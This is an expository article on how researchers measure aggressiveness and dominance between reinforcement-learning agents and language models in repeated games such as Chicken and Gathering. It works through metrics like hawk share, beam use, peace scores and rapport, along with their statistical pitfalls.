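# Measuring aggression and dominance between learning agents in repeated games

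## Repeated games, learning agents and the meaning of dominance

A repeated game is a simple model of two parties who keep meeting over something they both want. At each meeting, each party either presses its claim or gives way, and receives a payoff that depends on both choices. When the parties are computer programs that adjust their behaviour to the payoffs they receive, play can settle into a pattern in which one presses nearly every time and the other gives way. Researchers call this dominance, a term borrowed from the study of animals, and they have several statistics for detecting and measuring it. Interpreting those statistics takes some game theory, a little knowledge of how the programs learn, and some care with the word "dominance".

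### Stage games and learners

A stage game is a single encounter, defined by a list of actions for each player and a table of payoffs for every combination of actions. The players choose at the same moment, without seeing each other's choice. In a repeated game, the same players play one stage game over and over. Hall, Porter and Dawkins (2019), in *Dominance, Sharing, and Assessment in an Iterated Hawk–Dove Game*, model animals that contest a resource. They call each playing of the stage game a round, and a round in which both players choose the aggressive action a fight. When they add up a player's payoffs over all rounds, they multiply each payoff by 0.995 for every earlier round, so a payoff about 138 rounds away counts half as much as the same payoff now.

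A player's policy gives the probability of each action in each situation the player can tell apart. Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026) write this probability as π(A | S) in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, where A is the action and S is the state. A learning agent is a player whose policy changes with the rewards it has received.

The two learning methods that matter most here are Q-learning and proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In the simplest form of Q-learning, the agent keeps an estimate Q of each action's value. After trying an action, it moves that estimate part of the way towards the reward r it received, so the new estimate is Q + α(r − Q), where α is the learning rate. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate but occasionally tries another. PPO instead works directly on the action probabilities, which a neural network outputs. After each batch of play,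 the algorithm adjusts the network to make actions that did better than expected more likely. It also clips the adjustment so that one unusual batch can't change the policy too much.

Both methods suit a single agent in a stationary environment. Kianercy and Galstyan (2011) point out in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* that this assumption fails when two agents learn together, because each agent's rewards shift as the other changes. An action that earned high rewards a thousand rounds ago may have done so only because the other agent had not yet adapted to it.

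### Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. If one swerves, that driver loses face, and if neither swerves, they crash. Biologists call the same game Hawk-Dove and describe it as two animals meeting at one piece of food. Each player either presses (hawk) or yields (dove). A player receives T for pressing against a yielder, R when both yield, S for yielding to a presser, and P when both press. The game is Chicken when T > R > S > P.

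In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) train their agents with payoffs of T = 5, R = 0, S = −2 and P = −10. The table lists A's payoff first.

| | B plays dove | B plays hawk |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays dove** | 0, 0 | −2, 5 |
| **A plays hawk** | 5, −2 | −10, −10 |

If B is certain to play hawk, A gets −10 from hawk and −2 from dove, so A should play dove. If B is certain to play dove, A gets 5 from hawk and 0 from dove, so A should play hawk. The same reasoning applies to B, so each player's best reply is the opposite of the other's action. The two combinations in which one player plays hawk and the other plays dove are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning that neither player can gain by changing its own action alone. Each equilibrium gives the hawk player 5 and the dove player −2, but the payoff table is symmetric, so the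 rules don't determine which player gets the higher payoff.

There is a third equilibrium, in which both players randomise. Let p be the probability that B plays hawk. A's expected payoff from hawk is −10p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 15p. From dove it is −2p. A has no reason to favour either action when

5 − 15p = −2p, so 13p = 5 and p = 5/13 ≈ 0.385.

If A also plays hawk with probability 5/13, B is equally indifferent, and neither can do better by changing.

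In this equilibrium, each agent presses in about 38 per cent of rounds. They fight in (5/13)², or about 15 per cent, of rounds. In another 47 per cent, one presses and the other yields, and in the long run each agent wins half of these rounds. Play is therefore quite aggressive, but neither agent dominates the other. Both do poorly, averaging about −0.77 a round, though the yielding agent in a one-sided equilibrium does worse, at −2, and cannot improve on that by changing only its own play.

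The 5/13 comes entirely from the payoffs. In general, the equilibrium probability of pressing is p = (T − R) / [(T − R) + (S − P)], where T − R is the gain from pressing against a yielder and S − P is the gain from yielding to a presser. The Hawk-Dove example of Kianercy and Galstyan, with payoffs of 1, 0, −1 and −3, gives one third. In the classical version from which Hall and colleagues start, with a resource worth 1 and a fight that does damage c, the formula reduces to 1/c. When fights do less damage, agents play hawk more often in the mixed equilibrium, without any change in their character.

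Learning agents mostly don't seem to stay at the mixed equilibrium. If B happens to drift up to playing hawk 45 per cent of the time, hawk is worth −1.75 to A and dove −0.90, so A learns to yield more. Hawk then becomes more profitable for B, who learns to play it more, and each change reinforces the other until the pair is close to one of the lopsided equilibria.

Kianercy and Galstyan work this out for Q-learners that choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q / temperature), so that play is nearly random at high temperatures and nearly greedy at low ones. They show in detail that in coordination games, where matching the other player pays, low-temperature learners move toward equilibria in which each player mostly plays one action, and away from the mixed equilibrium. They report a similar structure for Hawk-Dove. With the payoffs above, their stability condition gives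 a changeover temperature of about 3.2. This is a lot of exploration, since an agent that valued hawk 5 points above dove would still play dove about one round in six. Agents that explore less than this should break the symmetry.

The analysis describes idealised, averaged Q-learning, so it proves nothing about PPO. But the PPO agents of Rachum and colleagues also ended up in one-sided pairs. *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves* (2025) reports a similar outcome in another setting, where agents started from symmetric positions and settled on an asymmetric protocol.

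### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Swapping the two lowest payoffs in Chicken's ranking, so that T > R > P > S, produces the Prisoner's Dilemma. Yielding is then called cooperating, and pressing is called defecting. The letters originally come from this game, and *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* defines them as temptation (T), reward (R), sucker (S) and punishment (P). *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies* gives the usual values as T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

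| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 5 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, while cooperating earns 3 and 0. Defecting is therefore better whatever the other player does, so the only equilibrium of the stage game is mutual defection, which gives each player 1 even though mutual cooperation would give each 3.

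The difference from Chicken matters for measuring dominance. In Chicken, it makes sense to yield to an opponent committed to pressing, so a one-sided pattern can last without anything else sustaining it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent on the losing side can always raise its payoff for the round from 0 to 1 by defecting too. If it keeps cooperating while the other agent mostly defects, either it has not finished learning or the other agent's responses to its moves make cooperation worthwhile.

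In the classical Hawk-Dove game of Hall and colleagues, the cost of fighting, c, determines whether the game is Chicken (c above 1) or a Prisoner's Dilemma (c between 0 and 1). We therefore can't infer which of the two games the agents are playing just because an action is labelled "hawk".

### Strategies with a memory of one round

To describe how one agent responds to another, researchers often use memory-one strategies, which choose the next action from the outcome of the last round only. Two players with two actions each can produce four outcomes, so four probabilities of cooperating describe the whole strategy. (*Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* adds a fifth number for the opening move.) Some famous strategies are of this kind:

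| Probability of cooperating after… | both cooperated | it cooperated, the other defected | it defected, the other cooperated | both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit for tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grim | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pavlov | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Tit for tat copies the other player's last move. Pavlov repeats its own move after a good payoff and switches after a bad one. The notation also works for Chicken, with dove in place of cooperate.

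In *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2021), each agent's state is the pair of actions played in the last round, so the agent learns a memory-one strategy. A Q-learner therefore keeps eight estimates, one for each of the two actions after each of the four outcomes.

The *reactive* strategies in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) are simpler still, and they show why responses matter so much. A reactive strategy depends only on the other player's last move, so two probabilities define it: the chance of cooperating after the other player cooperated, and the chance after it defected. The first minus the second is the strategy's reciprocity, r. In the paper's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a cooperator loses c and the other player gains b, with b greater than c. If an agent cooperates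 a little more often, it gives up c for each extra unit of cooperation, and an opponent with reciprocity r cooperates r units more in return, which is worth br. Cooperating more therefore raises the agent's payoff exactly when r is greater than c/b. An unconditional opponent, such as one that always cooperates or always defects, has r = 0, so a selfish learner will learn to defect against it.

Differences in learning rate between agents can also affect whether they cooperate. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 learners, each of which adjusted its strategy in small steps in the direction that most increased its own average payoff. When all of them had a learning rate of 0.2, the population ended in unconditional defection. When the rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39, with the same average, it ended close to full cooperation, with strategies that cooperated in response to cooperation and forgave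 about half of all defections. The game and the learners' objective were the same in both cases, so a high rate of defection in a trained agent may reflect the speeds at which the agents around it learned.

Conditional play can also favor one player. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) showed that one player alone can enforce an unfair split of the rewards, through a type of strategy now called extortion.

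Not every learning agent can respond in this way. The agents of Rachum and colleagues observe only the identity of their current opponent, not what it did last time. Their policies change after every 512 episodes, and between updates an agent cannot respond to a particular provocation. Past clashes affect its behavior only through its network's weights, as a general readiness to act aggressively toward that opponent.

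### Dominance, and what people confuse with it

The idea of dominance comes from watching chickens. According to Strauss, Curley and colleagues (2022), in *The centennial of the pecking order*, the Norwegian Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe began recording which hens pecked which at the age of ten, and published the resulting "pecking order" in 1922. If hen A pecked hen B, then B did not peck A. Holme (2022), in *Universality out of order*, adds that A was not necessarily stronger, bigger or older. The two hens seemed to settle which would peck the other at their first meeting, and mostly kept to that afterwards. This closely resembles a lopsided equilibrium in the game of Chicken, where one player yields to the other and which one yields is arbitrary.

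Dominance between agents is unrelated to the "dominant strategy" of game theory, which is an action that gives a player the highest payoff whatever the other player does. Defecting is a dominant strategy in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but when both agents defect, neither dominates the other. In Chicken, one agent can easily come to dominate the other even though the game has no dominant strategy.

The modern definition in biology, which Strauss and colleagues take from a review by Drews, treats dominance as a property of a pair of individuals who contest repeatedly. The outcome consistently favours the same individual, and there is "a default yielding response of its opponent rather than escalation". Rachum and colleagues measure this in learning agents by how much more often one agent plays hawk than the other when the two meet. They call the size of that gap "rapport".

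Unlike a dominance relationship, an aggressive act is a single move in one round. In the mixed equilibrium of Chicken, agents often act aggressively, but neither dominates the other. Once a dominance relationship is well settled, the agents almost never fight, because the subordinate gives way first. Ranking pairs by how often they fight would therefore class the most lopsided pair as the most peaceful.

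A payoff advantage is also different from dominance, though people understandably confuse the two. With the payoffs Rachum and colleagues use, the dominant agent earns 7 more points per round than the subordinate. That gap comes from their payoff table, and they suggest a variant in which being dominant carries a penalty.

One agent can also outscore another without a dominance relationship between them. Suppose tit for tat plays 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against always defect. In the first round, tit for tat cooperates and gets 0 while the defector gets 5. Both then defect and get 1 in each remaining round, so the defector wins 104 to 99, although tit for tat gave way only once. Inferring dominance from that score would be similar to a mistake primatologists made in the mid-twentieth century. Strauss and colleagues recount that these researchers often used access to food or mates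 as a proxy for dominance, until studies began to show that aggression, mating and access to food often had little to do with one another.

An intention to subdue is the goal of making the other agent back down or leaving it worse off. Rachum and colleagues do not train their agents to pursue this goal. Each agent learns to raise its own score, and the opponent's score is not part of what the algorithm maximises. The researchers count an agent as aggressive when it chooses the action that lowers the other's reward, so they are describing an effect of the action.

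An agent's moves may not show whether it wants to beat its opponent or only to raise its own score. In the Chicken table above, an agent that maximises the gap between the two scores would always play hawk, because hawk gives a gap of 7 instead of 0 against a dove, and of 0 instead of −7 against a hawk. An agent that cares only about its own score also plays hawk every time if its opponent always yields, so the two records would be identical. They would differ only if the opponent began to play hawk. The second agent would then learn to yield, while the first would keep playing hawk and score −10 a round.

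## Counting aggressive actions

The simplest way to measure aggression is to decide which action counts as aggressive and work out how often an agent takes it. Rachum and colleagues define an agent's aggressiveness, g, as

g = (rounds in which the agent took the aggressive action) / (all rounds counted).

An agent that plays hawk in 130 of 200 rounds has an aggressiveness of 0.65. This score depends on which action the researcher labels aggressive, which rounds they count, what denominator they use, and how they average over opponents and training runs. Any of these choices can change which of two agents looks more aggressive.

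### From moves to a share

Rachum and colleagues formally define an agent's aggressive action as the one it plays in the equilibrium it prefers. Informally, they describe it as the action that reduces the other agent's reward. In Chicken, hawk fits both definitions. The formal definition doesn't work in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the stage game has only one equilibrium and so neither agent has a preferred one. Defecting still fits the informal definition, since it cuts the other agent's payoff from 3 to 0 if the other agent cooperates and from 5 to 1 if the other agent defects.

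The size of the reduction can vary a lot, though. With the Chicken payoffs used earlier, playing hawk lowers a yielding opponent's payoff by 2 points (from 0 to −2) and a pressing opponent's by 15 (from 5 to −10). Either way, the count goes up by one, so two agents can have the same aggressiveness after doing very different amounts of damage.

An agent's aggressiveness is easier to interpret against a baseline. An agent that picks at random between two actions has an aggressiveness of about 0.5, while both agents have 0.38 in the mixed equilibrium of the same Chicken game. An agent at 0.45 is less aggressive than random play but more aggressive than the equilibrium, so calling it "aggressive" means little unless the researcher says which baseline they are using.

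The choice of rounds matters because learning agents change how they play. Suppose an agent plays hawk in 50 per cent of its first 1,000 rounds, while it is still exploring, and in 5 per cent of the next 1,000. Its aggressiveness over all 2,000 rounds is 0.275, which is far from its rate in either period.

Averaging over opponents causes a similar problem. In a group of six agents that all meet equally often, an agent that always presses three opponents and always yields to the other two has a settled relationship with each, and its overall aggressiveness is 0.6. An agent that presses every opponent in 60 per cent of rounds also scores 0.6, but it may have no settled relationship with any of them.

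Rachum and colleagues encountered this in their own data. When they plotted each agent's aggressiveness towards the whole group, the values settled at roughly evenly spaced levels, which they explain by the number of opponents each agent dominates. (They give the step between levels as 1/N, or a sixth for six agents, but it should be a fifth because each agent has five opponents.) They confirmed the explanation by computing aggressiveness separately for each pair of agents and taking the difference, which is the pair's rapport.

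### Beam use in Gathering

The measure goes back to *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017). They objected that aggression in a game like Chicken is a single move, whereas in real conflicts it takes many steps and comes in degrees. So they built games in which agents have to learn both whether and how to be aggressive.

In one of these games, Gathering, two agents move around a grid and collect apples worth 1 point each. An apple grows back some time after an agent takes it. At each step an agent chooses one of eight actions: moving in one of four directions, turning left or right, standing still, or firing a beam straight ahead. Two hits remove the other agent from the game for a set number of steps. Hits do not directly change either agent's score. Each agent learned by Q-learning, using a neural network to estimate the value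 of each action.

Leibo and colleagues measured aggressiveness by dividing an agent's number of beam actions by the time during which both agents were in play. If an agent fires 60 times in a 1,000-step episode and its rival is out of the game for 400 of those steps, its beam-use rate is 60/600 = 0.10. Dividing by all the steps would give 0.06. The smaller denominator makes sense because the shooter has nobody to aim at while its rival is away. If all steps counted, an agent that aims well would seem less aggressive than one that keeps missing. The measure only partly corrects for opportunity, since a rival on the far side of the map is in play but may be out of reach.

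After 40 million steps of training, agents fired the beam more where apples grew back slowly and where hits removed a rival for longer. The removal time, which the paper calls "conflict cost", penalizes the target and gives the shooter more time alone with the apples. The differences between environments appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When the beam-use rate changed with further training, it almost always rose.

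The algorithm was the same throughout, so these differences in aggressiveness came from the environment. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards also fired more, presumably because the benefit of removing a rival only comes later. When apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, even these agents did not learn to attack.

Agents with larger networks fired more in Gathering but cooperated more in a second game, Wolfpack, in which two wolves chase prey and earn more if both are close by at the capture. Leibo and colleagues explain both results by how hard each behavior is to learn. Hitting a moving rival is harder than picking up apples, and hunting together is harder than hunting alone. If they are right, a low beam-use rate may come from an agent that never learned to aim, so we can't take it as a sign of restraint.

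Not every shot is hostile. During training, the share of steps in which agents acted at random fell from 100 per cent to 10 per cent. One random action in eight is a shot, so an agent with no use for the beam would still fire in 12.5 per cent of steps at the start and 1.25 per cent at the end, when it would fire about 12 times in a 1,000-step episode. A miss also counts the same as a hit. Hits earn no reward, so, as Leibo and colleagues point out, an agent's only reason to learn to fire is to get more apples.

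They define "cooperators" and "defectors" by setting two thresholds on this continuous rate. A policy below the lower threshold is cooperative, a policy above the upper one is defecting, and a policy in between is neither. They took peaceful policies from environments with many apples or short removals, and aggressive policies from environments with few apples and long removals. They then played these policies against each other and recorded the average scores in a payoff table. Most of the social dilemmas they found were Prisoner's Dilemmas. When both agents fire, they tend to take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while an agent that never fires back gets none.

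Frequent beam use and frequent hawk play are both called "aggressiveness", but they give the other agent opposite incentives. In Chicken, the best reply to an agent that always plays hawk is to yield, whereas an agent facing frequent beam use has an incentive not to yield.

### Counting from the victims' side

We can also measure aggression by what happens to the targets. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) did this in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, using a larger game where apples grow back faster near other apples. If the agents strip an area bare, nothing grows there again until the next episode. One hit from a beam removes an agent for 25 steps, again with no direct reward or penalty for either agent.

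Their "peace" score is

peace = (number of agents × number of steps − steps that agents spent removed) / number of steps.

This score is the average number of agents in play, so with 12 agents the maximum is 12. If 96 hits over 1,000 steps each remove an agent for 25 steps, the group loses 2,400 of its 12,000 agent-steps and the score is 9.6.

Misses have no effect on this score, which is an improvement on counting shots. But the score describes the whole group, so it is 9.6 whether one agent landed all 96 hits or every agent landed eight. It also depends on the rules, and the same 96 hits would have given 7.2 if the researchers had set the removal time to 50 steps.

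The peace score rose at first because the agents, which began by acting at random, found no benefit in firing and quickly stopped. Meanwhile they became better at harvesting, and after about 900 episodes they were good enough at it to deplete the apples. At the lowest point, they collected less than half as many apples per episode as they had when acting randomly. From about episode 1,500, they learned to remove one another, first when apples were scarce and later when they were more plentiful. The peace score fell steadily, while the total harvest recovered and ended slightly above its original level.

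Perolat and colleagues explain that removed agents can't harvest, so fewer agents are depleting the apples. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents learned much less sustainable policies. So in this game, more aggression accompanied a better outcome for the group.

This benefit had a limit. Late in training, an agent with a policy of firing earned more than one without, regardless of how many others fired. Every agent therefore had a reason to fire, but the group's average score was highest when seven agents did not. A fall in peace alone does not show whether the group moved towards that best mixture or past it.

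These two measures from 2017 are now dated, but researchers still use the ideas behind them. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), a study in which language models write the agents' policies, uses Gathering as a test and includes a measure based on which agents are still in play.

### The same count for attackers and punishers

Gao and Ventresca (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior*, also count shots. Their agents play Harvest, a close relative of the apple game above, in which the shooter loses 1 point per shot and the target loses 50 if hit. The researchers arrange the agents in a network and add the rewards of certain neighbours to each agent's own reward. One version includes all of an agent's neighbours. Another includes only those with whom it forms a triangle, or "clique", and a third includes those on the shortest path to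 the most central agent.

The agents trained with PPO for 100 million steps. The main experiments were repeated in five separate training runs, each with a different seed to set its random numbers. The paper defines aggressiveness as the number of times an agent fires in a 1,000-step episode.

They report "mean summed aggressiveness" values of around 20 at the end of training, but the axis on their graphs for the same period stops at 0.15. The larger figures therefore look like totals over a stage of training, and dividing them by 1,000 would not give the share of steps in which an agent fired. The figures are still useful for comparing agents within a stage.

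One of the networks, the "house", has five agents connected like a square with a triangular roof. Agents 1 and 2 have the most neighbours. The table gives the averages for the version in which agents care about all their neighbours.

| Stage of training | Agent 0 | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After early exploration | 3.58 | 1.99 | 2.13 | 3.57 | 5.73 |
| Middle | 40.13 | 77.83 | 37.93 | 39.11 | 75.06 |
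| End | 5.18 | 20.07 | 19.70 | 6.45 | 17.52 |

Agents 1 and 2 are the least aggressive of the five in the first stage but the most aggressive by the end. A researcher who stopped early would have drawn the opposite conclusion about how caring for more neighbours affects aggression.

In the version where agents care only about their clique, agents 1, 2 and 4 form the clique. One of them fired more than its partners, averaging 20.11 against 4.72. Gao and Ventresca say the difference is typically about threefold and, in rare cases, anywhere from twofold to fivefold, although these averages give a ratio of 4.3. They call the aggressive member's behaviour altruistic punishment, meaning that it accepts a loss to itself to drive off agents that would deplete the apples its partners need.

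The agents outside the clique averaged 20.25 aggressive actions, almost the same as the punisher. Gao and Ventresca call the outsiders' behaviour selfish and the punisher's altruistic, based mainly on their harvests, since the outsiders gathered more apples while the punisher gave some up. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive. "Altruistic" also needs qualifying, because the researchers included the partners' rewards in the punisher's training reward, so giving up apples for its partners could raise that reward. A more direct test would count shots by target and by what the target had just done, which is how researchers separate provoked from unprovoked aggression.

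Averaging over training runs can be misleading, as it was for a star-shaped network with one agent in the middle and four around it. When agents cared about all their neighbours, the central agent averaged 18.51 over five runs, the third highest of the five agents. But it averaged 37.02 in two of the runs, more than any other agent, and 6.18 in the other three, less than any other agent. The overall average makes it look moderately aggressive, which doesn't describe either group of runs.

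Gao and Ventresca noticed this and reported the two groups separately. They interpret the high values as success in learning a punishment policy and the low values as failure. Five runs show that both outcomes happen, but are too few to estimate reliably how often. With two successes in five, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 5 to 85 per cent.

### Daring and overproducing

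Researchers also count aggressive moves by language models. In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) had ten openly available models play five games against each other. Each model reads a description of the game and chooses an action. The models are not learning agents in the sense used so far, because their policies do not change with the payoffs they receive.

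Mammadli and colleagues recorded the share of rounds in Chicken in which each model chose to "dare", the same action as hawk. They call this share "risk appetite", although its formula is identical to the one for aggressiveness. They use the word "aggressiveness" only for a different game, Cournot duopoly, in which two firms each choose how much to produce and the price falls as total production rises. In that game, a model's aggressiveness is its quantity minus its opponent's, divided by the maximum quantity.

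The Cournot measure behaves quite differently from a count. Take a market in which the price is 100 minus total production and production costs nothing. If both firms produce 25, each earns 1,250. If both produce 45, the price drops to 10 and each earns 450. The second pair is in a ruinous price war, but the gap between the firms is zero in both cases, so neither firm counts as aggressive. In Chicken, the corresponding pair would both dare and both get a dare rate of 100 per cent. (The researchers have a separate cooperativeness score for Cournot, which would tell the two markets apart.)

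The measures are at least loosely related. The researchers found the combination of scores that best summarised the differences between the ten models, and in it daring in Chicken and outproducing the opponent in Cournot had weights of the same sign. They interpret this combination as competitiveness. It accounts for 43 per cent of the variation among the models, so a model's dare rate is a poor substitute for observing its play in Cournot.

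Dare rates varied widely, even between models from the same family. Of the three versions of IBM's Granite4.1, the one with 8 billion parameters dared in 96 per cent of rounds, while those with 3 billion and 30 billion never dared. The dare rate therefore didn't simply rise or fall with model size.

Daring did not give the 8-billion version a high score in Chicken. On a scale from 0 to 100, it scored 69.6, compared with 87.5 for the 3-billion version and 87.3 for the 30-billion version. If 0 stands for a crash and 100 for daring against an opponent that swerves, the average score of a model that always dared would equal the percentage of opponents that swerved. The score of 69.6 therefore suggests that the 8-billion version met another daring model in about three rounds out of ten. Against opponents that always swerved, the same behaviour would have scored close to the maximum.

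The researchers ran each one-round match-up with 300 seeds. The models had no earlier rounds to respond to, so the results show a tendency to dare, not a dominance relationship. Two models that dare nearly every time would crash in nearly all 300 repetitions. Two learning agents that started out the same way would have strong reason to change, and one might learn to yield.

### How many repetitions are enough

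Mammadli and colleagues also asked how many seeds they needed to tell two models apart. They compare models A and B by letting both play the same M opponents, K times each. The smallest true difference in average score that they can expect to detect is

2.8 × √[(ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / M].

Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of each model's score across repeated plays against the same opponent, and ω² is the variance of the gap between A and B across opponents. The factor 2.8 comes from the usual standards of 5 per cent significance and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference.

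More seeds shrink the σ terms but do not change ω². Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, both σ's are 0.3, ω is 0.05, and there are eight shared opponents. The smallest detectable difference is about 0.19 with 5 seeds, 0.060 with 150, and 0.055 with 300. No number of seeds would bring it below about 0.05, so detecting smaller differences requires more opponents.

The real data followed this pattern. The share of model pairs that the researchers could tell apart levelled off at around 150 seeds, and in some games the differences stayed unclear even with 300. They contrast this with ordinary question-answering tests, where about five repetitions make the results much more stable.

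The figure of 150 rounds applies to differences in score, and comparing dare rates can take far fewer. A handful of rounds would be enough to distinguish a model that dares 96 per cent of the time from one that never does. Two agents near the middle of the range are harder to distinguish, because even with 150 independent rounds, a measured aggressiveness of 0.5 has a margin of error of about 0.08 either way.

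With learning agents, however, the rounds are not independent. An early accident can decide which of two agents becomes the aggressor, and all later rounds of that run then repeat the result. A million rounds from one run can measure that pair's aggressiveness very precisely but provide almost no information about how the next pair will behave. The relevant sample size is therefore the number of training runs. Gao and Ventresca had five per condition, and Rachum and colleagues had 300. The 300 seeds of Mammadli and colleagues are not comparable with either, because each was a single play of the game by already trained models.

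## When one agent dominates another

An agent's aggressiveness towards a whole group can hide who yields to whom, so Rachum and colleagues compare two agents, i and j, using only the rounds in which those two met. If g_i is i's aggressiveness towards j and g_j is j's towards i, then i dominates j when

g_i − g_j > η,

where η (eta) is a threshold between 0 and 1. In their runs, η was 0.55. The pair's rapport is |g_i − g_j|, the size of the gap regardless of which agent is ahead. The word suggests a friendly understanding, but a rapport of 1 means that one agent pressed in every round and the other in none.

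Suppose i plays hawk in 90 of its 100 rounds with j, and j plays hawk in 20. The gap is 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70, which is above the threshold, so i dominates j.

### Why fights cancel out

Every round has one of four outcomes. Let a be the share of rounds in which i presses and j yields, b the share in which j presses and i yields, f the share in which they fight, and m the share in which both yield. The four shares add up to 1.

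Agent i plays hawk both when it gets its way and when the two fight, so g_i = a + f. In the same way, g_j = b + f. Subtracting gives

g_i − g_j = (a + f) − (b + f) = a − b.

Subtracting j's hawk moves from i's cancels out the fights and leaves how often i gets its way at j's expense, minus how often j gets its way at i's. In the example above, totals of 90 and 20 hawk moves are consistent with anywhere from 10 to 20 fights. With 10 fights, i gets its way 80 times and j 10 times. With 20 fights, i gets its way 70 times and j never does. The difference is 70 rounds in both cases.

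With a threshold of 0.55, the dominant agent must get its way in more than 55 per cent of rounds, and the subordinate in fewer than 22.5 per cent. The pair may still fight in almost 45 per cent of rounds, which is a lot for a relationship that biologists define by one side's readiness to yield.

The same cancellation happens in the payoffs. In Chicken, the agents receive equal payoffs when both fight or both yield, so neither outcome affects the gap between their scores. The gap per round is (T − S)(a − b), or 7(a − b) with the payoffs used earlier. Rapport is therefore the payoff gap in different units and, like any difference, doesn't measure how well or badly the agents are doing.

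### Two pairs with the same rapport

Consider two pairs of agents in which i gets its way in 60 per cent of rounds and j never does. In the remaining 40 per cent, both agents always fight in one pair and always yield in the other.

| | Fighting pair | Peaceful pair |
|---|---|---|
| i presses, j yields | 60% | 60% |
| Both press | 40% | 0% |
| Both yield | 0% | 40% |
| i's aggressiveness | 1.0 | 0.6 |
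| j's aggressiveness | 0.4 | 0 |
| Rapport | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| i's payoff per round | −1 | 3 |
| j's payoff per round | −5.2 | −1.2 |

In the fighting pair, i averages 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × (−10) = −1, and j averages 0.6 × (−2) + 0.4 × (−10) = −5.2. In the peaceful pair, the second term is zero, so the averages are 3 and −1.2. The gap is 4.2 points in both pairs, but the dominant agent in the fighting pair earns only 0.2 points more than the subordinate in the peaceful one.

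Learning should also change the two pairs differently. In the fighting pair, j would gain 8 points in every fight by yielding, so a learner in j's position should press less. In the peaceful pair, i would gain 5 points by pressing whenever it now yields, so a learner in i's position should press more. Both changes probably lead to the same equilibrium.

A rapport of zero is even less informative, because pairs with different payoffs can have it. Two agents that fight in every round earn −10 each, two that always yield earn 0 each, and two that take turns pressing average 1.5 each, the best they can do together in this game.

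Researchers could avoid this confusion by reporting all four shares, or any three, since the four add up to 1. The two aggressiveness values and the share of fights give the same information. Everything else can be calculated from these, including a/(a + f), the share of i's presses that j answers by yielding. That share is 60 per cent in the fighting pair and 100 per cent in the peaceful pair. It matches biologists' idea of dominance more closely than rapport does. *DomArchive*, a collection of a century of data on animals, also bases dominance on one member of a pair typically yielding.

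For the agents of Rachum and colleagues, the two aggressiveness values are nearly enough on their own. Within a generation (the 512 episodes between updates), these agents cannot respond to each other's moves, so they can't take turns, and the expected share of fights is g_i × g_j. Agents that remember the last round can coordinate, so their fights have to be counted. Two such agents with an aggressiveness of 0.5 might fight in none of their rounds or in half of them.

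Animal researchers also have to decide how to score fights. In *Non-random associations in group housed rats (Rattus norvegicus)*, the observers gave each group a little food and recorded who won each encounter. They scored an encounter as undecided when both rats were aggressive. Under this rule, an agent with 60 wins and 40 fights would have a record of 60 to 0, which looks like complete dominance. Its rapport would be 0.6, because fights are left out of the subtraction but still count in the number of rounds.

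### How much rapport arises by chance

Two agents with identical policies will almost never have exactly equal aggressiveness in a finite sample. In a group of six, each agent meets each of the other five in about a fifth of episodes, so a pair meets about 102 times in a generation.

Take two agents at the mixed equilibrium, where each presses with probability 5/13 and neither dominates. In any round, i gets its way with probability 5/13 × 8/13 ≈ 0.237, and j does so with the same probability. Score a round as +1 if i gets its way, −1 if j does, and 0 otherwise. The average score is then g_i − g_j. One round's score has a variance of 2 × 0.237 ≈ 0.473, so the standard deviation of the average over 102 rounds is

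√(0.473 / 102) ≈ 0.068.

Because rapport is an absolute value, positive and negative errors don't cancel out. A pair with no true difference therefore has an average rapport of about 0.8 standard deviations, or 0.054, which is the random baseline. A group of six has fifteen pairs, and the highest of fifteen chance values would typically be about 0.14, so the pair with the highest rapport can look lopsided by chance alone. Rachum and colleagues used the minimum rapport instead, which is safer because if the pair with the lowest rapport passes the threshold, every pair does.

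The baseline rises quickly as pairs meet less often. In an extended abstract of the same work, Rachum and colleagues report using groups of up to 20 agents. With 20 agents and 512 episodes, a pair meets about 27 times, and the standard deviation nearly doubles to 0.13.

With 102 meetings, a threshold of 0.55 is eight standard deviations from zero, so chance alone will practically never produce a dominance relationship. Even with 10 meetings, only about one pair in a hundred would pass the threshold by chance.

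Near the threshold, though, noise matters. Suppose i's true rate of getting its way is 60 per cent of rounds and j's is zero. The standard deviation is then √((0.6 − 0.6²) / 102) ≈ 0.048, and the measured rapport will fall below 0.55 in about one generation in seven. The relationship would appear to end and resume even though neither agent had changed.

Pooling several generations reduces the noise but can hide changes in dominance, because the agents learn between generations. If i dominates j for five generations and j then dominates i for five, their rapport over all ten is close to zero.

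### What other thresholds would do

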